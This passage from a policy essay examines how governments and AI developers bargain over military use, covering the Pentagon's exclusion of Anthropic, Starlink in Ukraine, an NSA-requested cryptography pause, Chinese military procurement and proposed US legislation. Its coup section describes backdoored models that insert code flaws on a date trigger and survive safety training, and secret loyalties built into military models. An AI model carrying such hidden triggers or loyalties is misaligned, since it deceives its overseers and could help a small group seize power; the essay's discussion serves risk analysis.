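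The Pentagon's experience in 2026 is also a reason to favor competition. The Pentagon could stop relying on Claude only because other companies had models good enough to replace it. If Anthropic had been a national champion with no close rival, the government would have had to accept its terms, try to compel it or do without its models. Competition also protects developers, since a government that buys from several companies has less reason to take control of any one of them.

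### Spreading the awards

The Pentagon doesn't seem to want a single champion, since it has spread its purchases widely. Hegseth's requirement for replaceable components should make switching suppliers easier. Officials may have learned from the defense industry, where the Pentagon encouraged mergers after the Cold War. The number of major aerospace and defense contractors fell from 51 to five, and the department later complained about the lack of competition.

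Spreading contracts among several developers also makes it harder for any one of them to use AT&T's argument. Weinberger could say that the country had one network and needed to keep it whole, but Hegseth would have trouble saying the same about OpenAI after his department had advertised seven other suppliers.

But several suppliers can still form a closed group. If all eight benefit from the same clearance rules and limits on foreign models, they share an interest in keeping both, even while they compete for contracts. The Pentagon also removed one of its strongest suppliers when it excluded Anthropic. Better evidence of open competition would be a new developer winning substantial classified work, or the Pentagon moving a large system to a cheaper model from outside the leading group. Reflection could become the first example, but its place on the list doesn't show how much work it has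 received.

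## Who gains power over whom

The Pentagon could stop using Claude because other companies sold something similar. Ukraine had no such choice in 2022, when its army came to depend on a satellite network controlled by one American businessman.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink is the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Two days after Russia invaded in February 2022, Ukraine's digital minister publicly asked Musk for the service, and SpaceX switched it on within hours. Ukrainian soldiers were soon using it to fly drones and aim artillery.

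In September 2022, Ukraine sent explosive sea drones toward the Russian fleet in Crimea, but they lost their Starlink connection and washed ashore. SpaceX already had a policy against letting Starlink support an attack on Crimea, which the Ukrainians didn't know about. Musk then turned down their emergency request to switch on coverage, saying that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". In the best-known version of this story, Musk secretly told engineers to turn off coverage there. That claim came from his biographer, Walter Isaacson, who retracted it just before his book came out, as Hetzner (2023) describes in *Elon Musk’s biography author Walter Isaacson is already forced to correct one*.

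The corrected version relies largely on what Musk told Isaacson. The correction still matters because refusing to extend a service is different from cutting it off during an attack.

Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk did cut off service elsewhere in September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. Surveillance drones lost their connection and artillery units had trouble aiming, according to Semafor's *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine’s Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive* (2025). Brovko, in *Elon Musk ordered Starlink to be turned off*, adds that engineers deactivated at least a hundred terminals in the Kherson region, which disrupted a plan to encircle Russian troops. Ukrainian officials called the Pentagon in a panic but got few explanations, according to the Reuters report in The Asian Age (2025).

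SpaceX called the report inaccurate, according to Particle.news' *New Reports Reveal Musk Ordered Starlink Blackout During Ukraine Counteroffensive*. The Kherson shutdown is less certain than the Crimea refusal, which Musk has confirmed. If the shutdown happened, it is the stronger example of a company's power, because soldiers lost a service they were already using.

SpaceX's position also helped it ask for money. In September 2022 it told the Pentagon that it couldn't keep funding the service in Ukraine, which it expected to cost almost $400 million over the next year. Musk backed down after the request became public, but by June 2023 the Pentagon was paying for Starlink there. This looks a little like hold-up, though SpaceX had been covering part of the cost, and it's reasonable to ask a customer to pay.

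An AI developer would find it harder to get this kind of power over the United States. SpaceX could turn off Starlink terminals from California, whereas Anthropic can't access a copy of Claude Gov once it is installed. OpenAI's cloud service is closer to Starlink. But the Pentagon has several suppliers and the president can invoke the Defense Production Act, while Ukraine had no comparable network to switch to and no way to compel an American company.

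### Soft nationalization

The government can also gain power over a developer through soft nationalization, which is control through contracts, orders and oversight, without ownership. This control can grow in stages, though officials may skip a stage or return to an earlier one.

| Stage | What officials can do | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Buying | Set terms of use by contract | In place, through any-lawful-use clauses |
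| Watching | Test models before release | Voluntary agreements, plus reported reviews by the National Security Agency |
| Permitting | Decide which research, releases or customers to allow | Export limits on two Anthropic models in June, later lifted; rules on cryptography under discussion |
| Managing | Choose directors or approve major decisions | No public example at a frontier developer |
| Owning | Run the company or merge it into a state project | No example; the White House has discussed only small stakes |

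The US government may already have more power over unreleased AI models than the public record suggests. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) examines these models more thoroughly than people realize, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several". He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". He doesn't name the models or explain what legal power officials used, so it's hard to tell whether officials gave orders or the companies took advice.

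The government controls which employees may know about a classified project, and an engineer who finds a problem may not be able to tell the company's own board. Officials can also take away an employee's clearance. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb and later opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. He kept his academic job but lost his influence on nuclear policy.

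There are good reasons to accept some of this control. A developer can't judge a foreign threat without intelligence that only the government has, and its customers can't check whether it protects its weights from spies. Soft nationalization also leaves companies free to compete and is easier to undo than a takeover. Its main weakness is that nobody has to vote on it. Congress would have to debate buying OpenAI, but requests and contract clauses can add up to a lot of control without anyone deciding how much the government should have.

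### The cryptography request

Encryption protects bank transfers and private messages with mathematical problems that are too hard to solve in practice. In private talks that began in the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on such problems. VandeHei writes that the companies hadn't broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials worried that China might steal the work, and the administration asked the companies to pause it.

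The public learned of the findings on December 2, when the NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some systems in current use, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). The agency urged everyone to move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses their researchers had separately found in the mathematics behind some widely used cryptography. The companies had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". They had also restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. The statement cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries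 from making similar discoveries, and it didn't announce a pause.

*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a December 7 Reuters report carried by Geo News, cites two unnamed sources who said all three companies had stopped the work at the NSA's request. One said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and both said Google's had nearly stopped in November. A day earlier, VandeHei had written that it was unclear whether all three had paused. The companies' statement is compatible with either account because it covers access and safeguards but not how much research continues.

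The NSA is now considering stricter rules, according to the same sources. People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency would see any significant findings first. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

The case for a pause is strong in the short term. Replacing encryption across the internet takes years, and a published attack would help criminals immediately. Sam Altman called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how it happens. So the companies may have agreed with the request rather than given in to it. But the NSA belongs to the department that had excluded Anthropic, so Anthropic also had a practical reason not to refuse.

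A long pause is harder to defend. Anthropic has already lost nearly two months to it, according to one source, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The comparison is rough because the 90 days refers to models in general, but a few more months could erase any American lead in this field. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the work themselves. A clearance rule could also shut out the many foreign researchers who work for American developers, some of whom could lose access to their own findings.

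The first look raises a different problem, because the NSA both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. It might report a flaw so that others can fix it, or keep the flaw secret and use it. The agency kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years and warned Microsoft only after someone had stolen the NSA's tool for exploiting it. In May 2017, attackers used that tool to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted British hospitals. This time the agency did warn the public, and VandeHei reports that it did so sooner than the companies expected.

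The NSA has tried informal control of this field before. In 1981 a panel of academics and officials recommended that researchers voluntarily send the agency their cryptography papers before publishing them. That system depended on the goodwill of researchers at many universities. In 2026 a request to three companies was reportedly enough to stop much of the leading American work. But the agency learned of the weaknesses only because the companies told it. The two sides needed each other, but once the companies had reported their findings, officials had much more say over what happened next.

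### A single government project

Centralizing development would take government control much further. Hastings-Woodhouse examines a scenario in which the United States builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) in one project under its direct control. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI.

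Buying the companies would be extremely expensive, because the Constitution requires fair compensation for property the government takes, and OpenAI and Anthropic alone were worth about $1.2 trillion at valuations reported earlier in 2026. It might be cheaper to use the Defense Production Act to direct so much computing power to the project that nobody else could train a frontier model. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a literal reading of the Act may allow this but notes that its feasibility is contested. Courts have never approved an order like this, so a president would be wise to ask Congress first.

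A central project would have some advantages. It could protect one set of weights instead of several, and it could stop work on a dangerous model without an American rival carrying on. Congress could also write the project's rules in advance. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a board of technical experts with legal authority to block the training of a new model, and a formal channel for staff to dissent. Nothing comparable applies to the informal requests described above, so an openly created project might be more accountable than soft nationalization.

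But a centralized project would also put all the most capable models under one chain of command. If its leaders chose a bad technical approach or ignored a warning, no other American developer could show that they were wrong. The government could no longer make suppliers compete for its business, and critics outside the project would have little to examine. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to centralize, but lists "internal power grabs" among the emergencies such a project should plan for.

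The Pentagon so far relies on commercial models and close variants of them, which mostly suggests that the government won't end up with separate technology. Some observers expect that it will, even without a central project, and Grogan predicts a "permanent divergence" between commercial AI and a classified track whose abilities the public can't see or measure. Restrictions on cryptography could create a divergence in that one field if only cleared staff could use a model's full abilities.

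### Could a small group seize power?

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a few people, or even one person, take over an established democracy. Whoever seized power could be a head of state, a general or the leader of an AI company. They start from the fact that seizing power has always required help from many people, who can refuse.

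In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got inside and voted 190–0 to end martial law less than three hours after the declaration. The Constitutional Court later gave part of the credit to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders passively. More obedient forces might have kept the lawmakers out.

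Next, the paper argues that leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them. Some evidence supports this. Models already do some of the work of analysts and clerks, and the Pentagon has asked developers for models that rarely refuse requests. But the United States has about 1.3 million active-duty troops, and software alone can't do physical tasks such as occupying a parliament. This step depends on a forecast that robots and autonomous weapons will become numerous and reliable enough to replace most of those troops.

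A developer's leaders might also build secret loyalties into models they sell to the military. In a laboratory experiment described in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behavior. However, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden objective, and three found it. The fourth had no access to the model's weights or training data. Simple hidden loyalties are therefore possible, but the claim that one could survive serious military testing and then guide a coup is a forecast.

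Finally, a few people might have exclusive access to AI that far surpasses everyone else's at hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design. Developers do hold back some of their strongest models, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The cryptography findings are evidence of the danger, because a small number of people knew for months about weaknesses that affect much of the internet. They also suggest that the danger is limited for now, since at least two companies had found such weaknesses separately. One group would need a much larger lead than any developer has publicly shown for exclusive access to decide a struggle for power. Davidson and colleagues think AI that speeds up its own development could create such a lead, but this is also a forecast.

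The early steps are therefore better supported than the later ones, and a coup would need several of the uncertain steps to succeed. The argument is still worth taking seriously because the damage would be enormous and a warning might come too late to help. It is most convincing as an objection to giving sole control to any one group, whether in a company or in the government.

The argument also applies to who decides what a model will refuse to do. American soldiers have a duty to disobey clearly unlawful orders, and a model trained to refuse such orders could serve as a similar check if models take over soldiers' work. That check would disappear if the president could have every refusal removed. But a developer that alone decides what the model refuses would gain the kind of hidden influence over the military that the paper warns about.

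### Who should limit military use?

The government holds that elected officials should decide, within the law, how to defend the country. Voters can remove a president but not an AI executive such as Dario Amodei or Elon Musk. People who like Anthropic's restrictions might object to an executive who refused to let a model help defend an ally. Only a few companies make frontier models, so if they all refused the same use, their refusal could amount to a national policy that nobody voted for.

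Developers answer that the law often doesn't cover their products' new capabilities. The main federal statute on email privacy, for example, dates from 1986. They also argue that declining a sale isn't the same as governing. If no law forbids a use, usually no law requires a company to help with it either, and Congress can pass one if it thinks the help is essential.

The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get a person's long-term location records from a phone company, but agencies can buy similar records from data brokers. In April 2024 the House voted 219–199 to close this gap, and the Senate never voted on the bill. Officials can fairly object that a developer shouldn't use a contract to impose limits that Congress hasn't passed. But Congress didn't approve AI analysis of these records either, and a developer that declines to help leaves the agency with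 all its existing powers. The developer's case seems stronger on surveillance with purchased data, especially since the Pentagon later accepted a limit on it in its agreement with OpenAI.

Autonomous weapons are a harder case. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, but they don't set an acceptable error rate for a model. Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". A developer may know that its model mistakes a civilian truck for a missile launcher once in 200 cases, but officers know more about the harm a real launcher could do if nobody fires at it. Some automatic weapons are also widely accepted, such as the Phalanx guns that have defended American ships from missiles since 1980. The developer therefore has a good claim to withhold a product it thinks is unreliable, but a weaker claim to decide how much risk a military should accept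 with a product that works.

In the Crimea case, Musk made a decision about escalation that most people would expect a government to make. He seemed to accept this, saying in 2023 that he would have turned on the coverage if President Biden had ordered it. Deferring to elected officials doesn't fully settle who should decide, because Ukraine's elected government wanted the attack to succeed and Musk's company answered to American law. A company can reasonably decline to extend its service to a new kind of attack if its customer knows the limit beforehand. Cutting off troops who already depend on the service, as Musk reportedly did in Kherson, is much harder to justify, because they have no time to find a replacement.

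The argument that government officials answer to voters assumes that voters can find out what those officials did. When the government made the cryptography request, officials had good reasons to act quickly and quietly, and no public statute specifies when a developer must stop studying the mathematics of encryption. But the public didn't know about the pause from October until early December, and it learned of the NSA's role from unnamed sources. A temporary secret that was later explained publicly would fit democratic control reasonably well, but a permanent clearance system that officials set up by private request would not, even if every company agreed to it.

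## How the bargain differs outside the United States

OpenAI and Anthropic are based in the United States, and the US government is also one of their customers. Most other governments are only customers, so they have less to threaten the developers with and less to offer them. China is the main exception, because it has strong developers of its own and its laws give officials wide power over them.

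### China's policy and its laws

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of linking its civilian and defense economies so that each can use the other's technology. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) dates an earlier version to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the current strategy in 2007, and Xi Jinping has used it to open military purchasing to civilian companies and universities. Officials hope that competition will improve an inefficient defense industry. The strategy includes many policies, but it doesn't make every company a military supplier.

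Article 7 of China's *National Intelligence Law* (2017) requires any organization or citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work in accordance with the law. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* describes the law as partly codifying existing practice, so companies probably faced similar demands before 2017.

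Because the duty concerns intelligence work, it would support a demand for a developer's user data more easily than an order to build a targeting system. Lawyers hired by Huawei argued in 2018 that Chinese law doesn't let officials make a company put back doors in its equipment. Their reading may be fair, but a company would have little chance to test it in court, because China's Administrative Litigation Law bars suits over acts of state in areas such as national defense. A separate 2010 law lets the government requisition civilian resources once it has ordered a national mobilization.

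Chinese officials can also hurt a company without invoking a security law. In November 2020 they stopped Ant Group, Alibaba's finance affiliate, from going public, days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticized financial regulators in a speech. The next April they fined Alibaba about $2.8 billion for antitrust violations. Regulators had real concerns about both companies, so nobody can be sure the speech was the cause. But an executive asked to help the army would probably remember the episode.

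### What Chinese procurement records show

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes many of its contract notices. McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices of AI-related awards from 2023 and 2024. State-owned companies and research institutes with defense ties were 11 of the top 15 winners. But almost three-quarters of the 338 organizations that won at least two contracts were companies that reported no state ownership. Most contracts were small. The 2,090 awards with a listed price totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000.

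These figures cover drones and virtual reality as well as language models, and they leave out classified contracts. Still, only 1,560 of the 3,789 organizations that bid won anything, which looks more like a commercial market than conscription. Winners can get subsidies, a better reputation, and invitation-only contracts with higher profit margins. The notices can't show what happens to a company that turns down a private request.

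There is also good evidence that the PLA wants to use leading Chinese language models. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of procurement documents for DeepSeek-based tools from a six-month period. Private integrators won most of the contracts. Reuters saw a dozen tenders that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen.

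McFaul and Bresnick describe several requests in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. One unit wanted a DeepSeek model for translation, flight path analysis and comparing images. Another wanted a cyber training range capable of "intelligent attack". In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which US export controls cover, for research using DeepSeek and Alibaba models. These requests may never have been filled.

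A tender that names DeepSeek is also weak evidence that DeepSeek agreed to help, because the company publishes its models' weights and an integrator can use them to build a military tool without asking. For the same reason, a Chinese developer that disliked military use of its models would have trouble preventing it after publishing the weights.

Some American claims go further than these records. In June 2025 an unnamed State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations that went "above and beyond open-source access", according to Capital Brief's *US accuses DeepSeek of aiding China’s military, evading export controls*. TVB News' *US official* (2025) adds that PLA procurement records mention the company more than 150 times. Those mentions are consistent with either willing support or an army using free software.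 The official may have had classified evidence, but the public can't check it. Generous and colleagues likewise describe "a tight integration between AI companies and the PLA", a stronger claim than the public notices can support.

The Pentagon made a related accusation on June 8, 2026, when it added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of companies that aid China's military. Tencent had been on the list since 2025 (Fortune, 2026). According to China Money Network's *Alibaba Sues U.S. Government to Remove It from ‘Chinese Military Company’ List* (2026), the Pentagon listed Alibaba because of its affiliation with the industry ministry and the agency that oversees state-owned companies. Such an affiliation does not show that Alibaba built anything for the army. Alibaba denied the accusation and sued.

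On October 26 a federal judge in California ordered the government to stop enforcing a related restriction that kept the Pentagon from doing business with companies that lobby for Alibaba (Baptista and Chen, 2026, *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*). The judge didn't rule on the listing itself, according to the Chinese news report *阿里巴巴起诉美国防部获胜，特朗普政府一项禁令被叫停* (凤凰网, 2026). The case shows how much court review can differ between countries, since Alibaba could challenge the Pentagon in an American court but would probably struggle to challenge the PLA in a Chinese one.

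PLA researchers share some of the doubts about reliability that Anthropic raised with the Pentagon. Cheung and Lau cite experts at an artillery academy who found that one DeepSeek model sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Others complained that tests used too few samples to support firm conclusions.

### The European exemption, Mistral and Britain

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", including by private contractors. EU governments wanted the exemption because the EU treaties leave national security to each member state. Critics worried that officials could avoid the Act by calling ordinary surveillance a security matter.

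The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If an army lends its crowd-monitoring system to the police for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies to that use. A company that sells one system to both armies and businesses must also meet the civilian rules, though the army's use stays exempt. The exemption covers systems, not general-purpose models, so a developer that sells such a model in Europe must still meet its duties for that model. Military work therefore gives a developer little protection from the Act in its main business.

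The exemption doesn't give any government access to a model, so France has bought access from Mistral, a Paris developer founded in 2023. The armed forces ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, signed a first memorandum with the company in March 2025. A three-year framework agreement followed on December 16, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*. The agreement covers the armed forces and public bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission. Marchandon quotes Mistral's statement that its models will run on France's own infrastructure, which should make it hard for the company to cut off a model after delivery.

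Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026) describes joint research on robotics and on models built into equipment. Civilian agencies are customers too. In November 2025 the French government agreed to test Mistral's models in its digital services until June 2026, under the ministère de l’économie's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025). Caisse des Dépôts, a public financial group, then bought 40,000 licenses, with an option to expand to 100,000, according to Torregano's *CDC Partners with Mistral AI* (2026). France's public investment bank also owns shares in Mistral.

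Steady demand from the French state helps Mistral compete with much larger American rivals, and France gets a supplier that no foreign government can order to stop. But France may pay for weaker models, and its preference for a French supplier gives Mistral some bargaining power. If the relationship fails, France can requisition goods and services and put defense orders first. A 2023 military planning law strengthened these powers, and French courts can review their use.

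Britain relies mainly on American companies. In 2025 it signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, covering public services and cooperation with the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. Developers get expert criticism and a government partner they can mention to other customers. Britain gets early access to some models, but the memorandums aren't legally binding, so a developer could end that access without breaking a contract.

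### Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200

In August 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's counterpart to the National Security Agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Sources in the unit said the recordings had helped officers prepare airstrikes in Gaza. Microsoft had said in May that it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people there, but after the report it hired outside lawyers to investigate.

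On September 25, during the war, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defense ministry. He said Microsoft doesn't provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The investigators had used Microsoft's own business records, which supported parts of the newspaper's account, and hadn't read the customer's files.

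Microsoft could do this because it ran the service itself, which Anthropic doesn't do with Claude Gov. But Microsoft's decision may not have ended the surveillance. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of Microsoft's Dutch data center soon after the first article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Microsoft also kept its other work for the Israeli military.

Israel could argue that intelligence services need this data to prevent attacks, and that an American company shouldn't decide how Israel fights a war. Microsoft could answer that its terms already banned mass surveillance, and that it withdrew only the services involved. That was a much narrower step than dropping Israel as a customer, but a military that learns of such a decision during an operation may not have time to move its data.

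Israel had tried to prevent this problem with other suppliers. The Guardian reported in October 2025 that Israel's $1.2 billion cloud contract with Google and Amazon, signed in 2021, bars the companies from suspending service even if Israel breaks their usual terms. Google has said its terms of service apply to the contract. If the reported clause is real, Israel negotiated in 2021 something like the any-lawful-use clause that the Pentagon demanded from Anthropic years later.

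### Why the incentives differ

| Government and supplier | Can the supplier refuse? | Can courts review an order? | Supplier's home | Government's alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Anthropic | Yes, at the risk of exclusion | Yes | Domestic | Several close rivals |
| China and its developers | They choose whether to bid, but refusing an intelligence request is risky | Unlikely on defense matters | Domestic | Several developers, many with open weights |
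| France and Mistral | Yes, unless the government uses emergency powers | Yes | Domestic | Few French rivals; American and open-weight models |
| Israel and Microsoft | Yes, and it did | Yes, but an Israeli order has limited force abroad | Foreign | Other American cloud companies |
| Britain and US developers | Yes | Yes, but a British order has limited force abroad | Foreign | Several, nearly all American |

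Where a developer is based matters because a foreign government usually has less power to hurt it. In the earlier worked example, accepting the government's terms cost the developer $400 million. If a foreign government could do only $250 million of damage, the developer should refuse even if punishment is certain.

As in the American case, court review makes it safer for a supplier to refuse a government, and competition from other suppliers makes it riskier. Competition also protects the government if a supplier leaves. Unit 8200 could look for another cloud company, but Ukraine had no comparable replacement for Starlink.

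### How allies reacted in 2026

A country that buys an American model depends on the US government as well as the developer, and could lose access without having done anything wrong. Allies saw this in June 2026, when US export restrictions led Anthropic to disable two models for all customers.

On June 19 France declared defense AI an essential security interest. The ministère des Armées' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) cites rapid changes on the battlefield and the need to be ready for a possible high-intensity conflict by 2030. The wording resembles an exception in the EU treaties for essential security interests, which can free governments from ordinary procurement rules, so the declaration may help France favor domestic suppliers. The declaration also fits a concern about dependence on Washington, but France chose Mistral months before the Anthropic dispute and the export restrictions,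 so neither can explain that choice.

South Korea is also paying for domestic models. It chose five teams in 2025 and dropped two in January 2026, including Naver, whose model used a component from Alibaba's Qwen. Other allies continue to work with American suppliers. NATO bought Palantir's Maven system in 2025, and Britain has kept its agreements with American developers. Building a competitive model is expensive, and because many allies already rely on American intelligence and weapons, replacing an American AI supplier would remove only part of their dependence.

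Open-weight models are a cheaper option, and as Grogan points out, they keep working even if the supplier runs out of money. But the government still needs somewhere to run the model, and it may have to wait for someone else to publish a better one. France buys from Mistral but still depends on American suppliers. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, an American company, helped build Asgard, France's classified AI supercomputer, and Mistral relies on Nvidia chips, which Washington can also restrict.

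## Rules that would change the incentives

Allied governments mostly respond to their dependence by paying for their own models. The United States can also change the rules for how its government and its developers bargain. Congress considered several changes in 2026, most of them in the annual defense authorization bill, one of the few bills it passes nearly every year.

### Limits written by Congress

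Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about whether a supplier may rule out a lawful use. If Congress made a disputed use unlawful, a contract clause allowing "any lawful use" would no longer cover it. Developers would not have to refuse that use themselves, so none could lose a contract to a less cautious rival or be punished by officials for refusing.

Senate Democrats had settled on the defense bill as the right place for such limits by March, according to Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026). The main texts differ a good deal:

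| Text | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act | Ban autonomous killing without human authorization, AI spying on Americans, and AI launch of nuclear weapons | Introduced March 17 |
| Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill | Bar most fully autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and keep AI out of nuclear targeting as well as launch | Introduced June 2 without cosponsors |
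| Senate defense bill | Require human judgment over force, and ban AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons | Approved in committee June 10 |
| House defense bill, committee version | Tell the Pentagon to update its own weapons policy within a year | The full House had passed a defense bill by mid-October |

The Senate committee's text is the more detailed of the two defense bills. Liang (2026) explains in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also collect reports of failures and near misses. According to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*, Republicans accepted this language into the committee's starting draft, which Slotkin took as "a real sign" of agreement between the parties.

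But the text probably wouldn't have settled the Anthropic dispute. It allows lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It is also less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals. The Pentagon could therefore still have asked for much of what Anthropic refused to provide.

The Pentagon has said its guidelines already forbid mass surveillance and autonomous decisions to kill, according to BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans*. A statute would still add a constraint, because the department can rewrite its own guidelines. A stronger objection to a statute is that limits written in 2026 may not suit the weapons of 2029, and an enemy may not observe them. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) suggest in *The NDAA* that detailed rules expire after one or two years so that Congress must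 revisit them. That would keep the rules current, but they could also lapse during a war, when Congress might be least willing to renew them.

### A hearing before exclusion

A second group of remedies would make it harder for the government to punish a supplier that refuses its terms. Congress could amend the 2018 supply-chain law, 41 U.S.C. 4713, in three ways:

1. Define supply-chain risk as covert or hostile conduct, as Judge Henderson read it.
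2. Require notice before exclusion unless officials explain what harm the delay would cause.
3. Require officials to list the milder measures they considered and say why each would fail.

The tech industry wants something like this. In CCIA's *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute* (2026), the trade group's president argued that officials should use designations with "discretion and proper procedure". The Senate defense bill has a section on supply-chain risk information, according to Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), but the section's title doesn't mention a right of reply for suppliers.

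Advance notice has a precedent in a more sensitive field. In 2001 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the State Department generally had to warn an Iranian opposition group, and show it the unclassified evidence, before listing it as a terrorist organization. Anthropic got a chance to respond only after Hegseth signed the determination.

The government's best reply to the first change is that an honest supplier can still stop a mission. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once kept it from doing what government users asked. If exclusion required bad intent, the Pentagon would have no quick way to get such a model out of its contractors' products. Congress could create a separate power to remove a product because its terms don't suit the military. Officials would use it without calling the supplier a security risk, and it would affect only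 the Pentagon's own systems.

Secrecy is harder to deal with. Under the older law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, officials can withhold their reasons if they find that disclosure would do more harm than secrecy, according to the legal reference site PolicyRisk. A supplier can't rebut evidence it hasn't seen. Judges can read secret files in private, and lawyers with clearances sometimes can too, but neither group knows the product as well as the company's engineers.

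Anthropic wants a judge involved in decisions about releasing models as well. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that under a draft bill the company circulated in October, a court could block a frontier model only over an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. Anthropic had an obvious interest in such a limit after the June export restrictions. The bill's weak point is the requirement that the threat be imminent, because someone may already have copied the model by then.

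### Suppliers the military can swap

If the Pentagon can change models easily, no developer can use the military's dependence to demand better terms. To switch easily, officials need a common way to connect models to military software, a shared set of tests, and at least one backup model that has already passed those tests.

Suppose a spare supplier costs $10 million a year, and losing the main supplier without a spare would cost $200 million in delays. The spare is worth paying for if the chance of losing the main supplier is above 5 percent a year. After 2026, few officials would estimate that chance at less than 5 percent.

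Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon and intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so they could quickly adopt the best models from several vendors. The Senate bill has sections on competition in AI procurement and on adding alternative models to the Pentagon's generative AI platform. The shared tests will take longer. The 2026 defense act gives the Pentagon until June 2027 to write a standard framework for assessing models, and until January 2028 to assess its major systems with it. Developers will have released several generations of models by then. Basumallik and colleagues point out that a "major" system must have at least 500 users a year, so the framework might not cover a powerful model that only a few planners use.

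Two models with the same average score can make different mistakes. A team that has learned where Claude goes wrong has to do the same for Grok, perhaps during an operation. Regular practice with the backup model would help, but it takes up staff time that the software is supposed to save.

Developers have a different complaint, that suppliers the government can easily replace have little power to insist on any limit. The government would say that this is how a competitive market should work. But it makes limits set by Congress more important, because competition would weaken the ones developers set themselves.

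### Computers and models the public owns

Sitaraman and Pascal want the government to own and run some AI capacity so that it depends less on companies. The cheapest version is a set of government data centers that run several developers' models. The government could also adapt open-weight models as a fallback. The most ambitious version is a public laboratory that trains its own frontier models.

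The first version is partly under way. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which uses the national laboratories' supercomputers for AI in science, and the Senate bill has a section on prototypes of secure AI data centers. Even if it owned the data centers, the government would still depend on companies, because the chips come from Nvidia and the best models come from AI developers.

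A public laboratory would go further, but it would have to compete for researchers whom companies pay millions of dollars a year. The Pentagon could afford one training run, but to keep up with the companies it would need a strong team and a new run every few months. Congress might fund the laboratory for years and get a model the military doesn't want to use.

If a government laboratory trained its own frontier model, no outside company could refuse a use of it. The only remaining limits would be statutes, courts and the consciences of public employees, so Congress should set limits on use before it pays for such a model. The middle option, an adapted open-weight model, seems the best value for now. It would be weaker than frontier models, but the government could use it to keep basic services running if a supplier left, and so would be under less pressure to compel or rescue suppliers.

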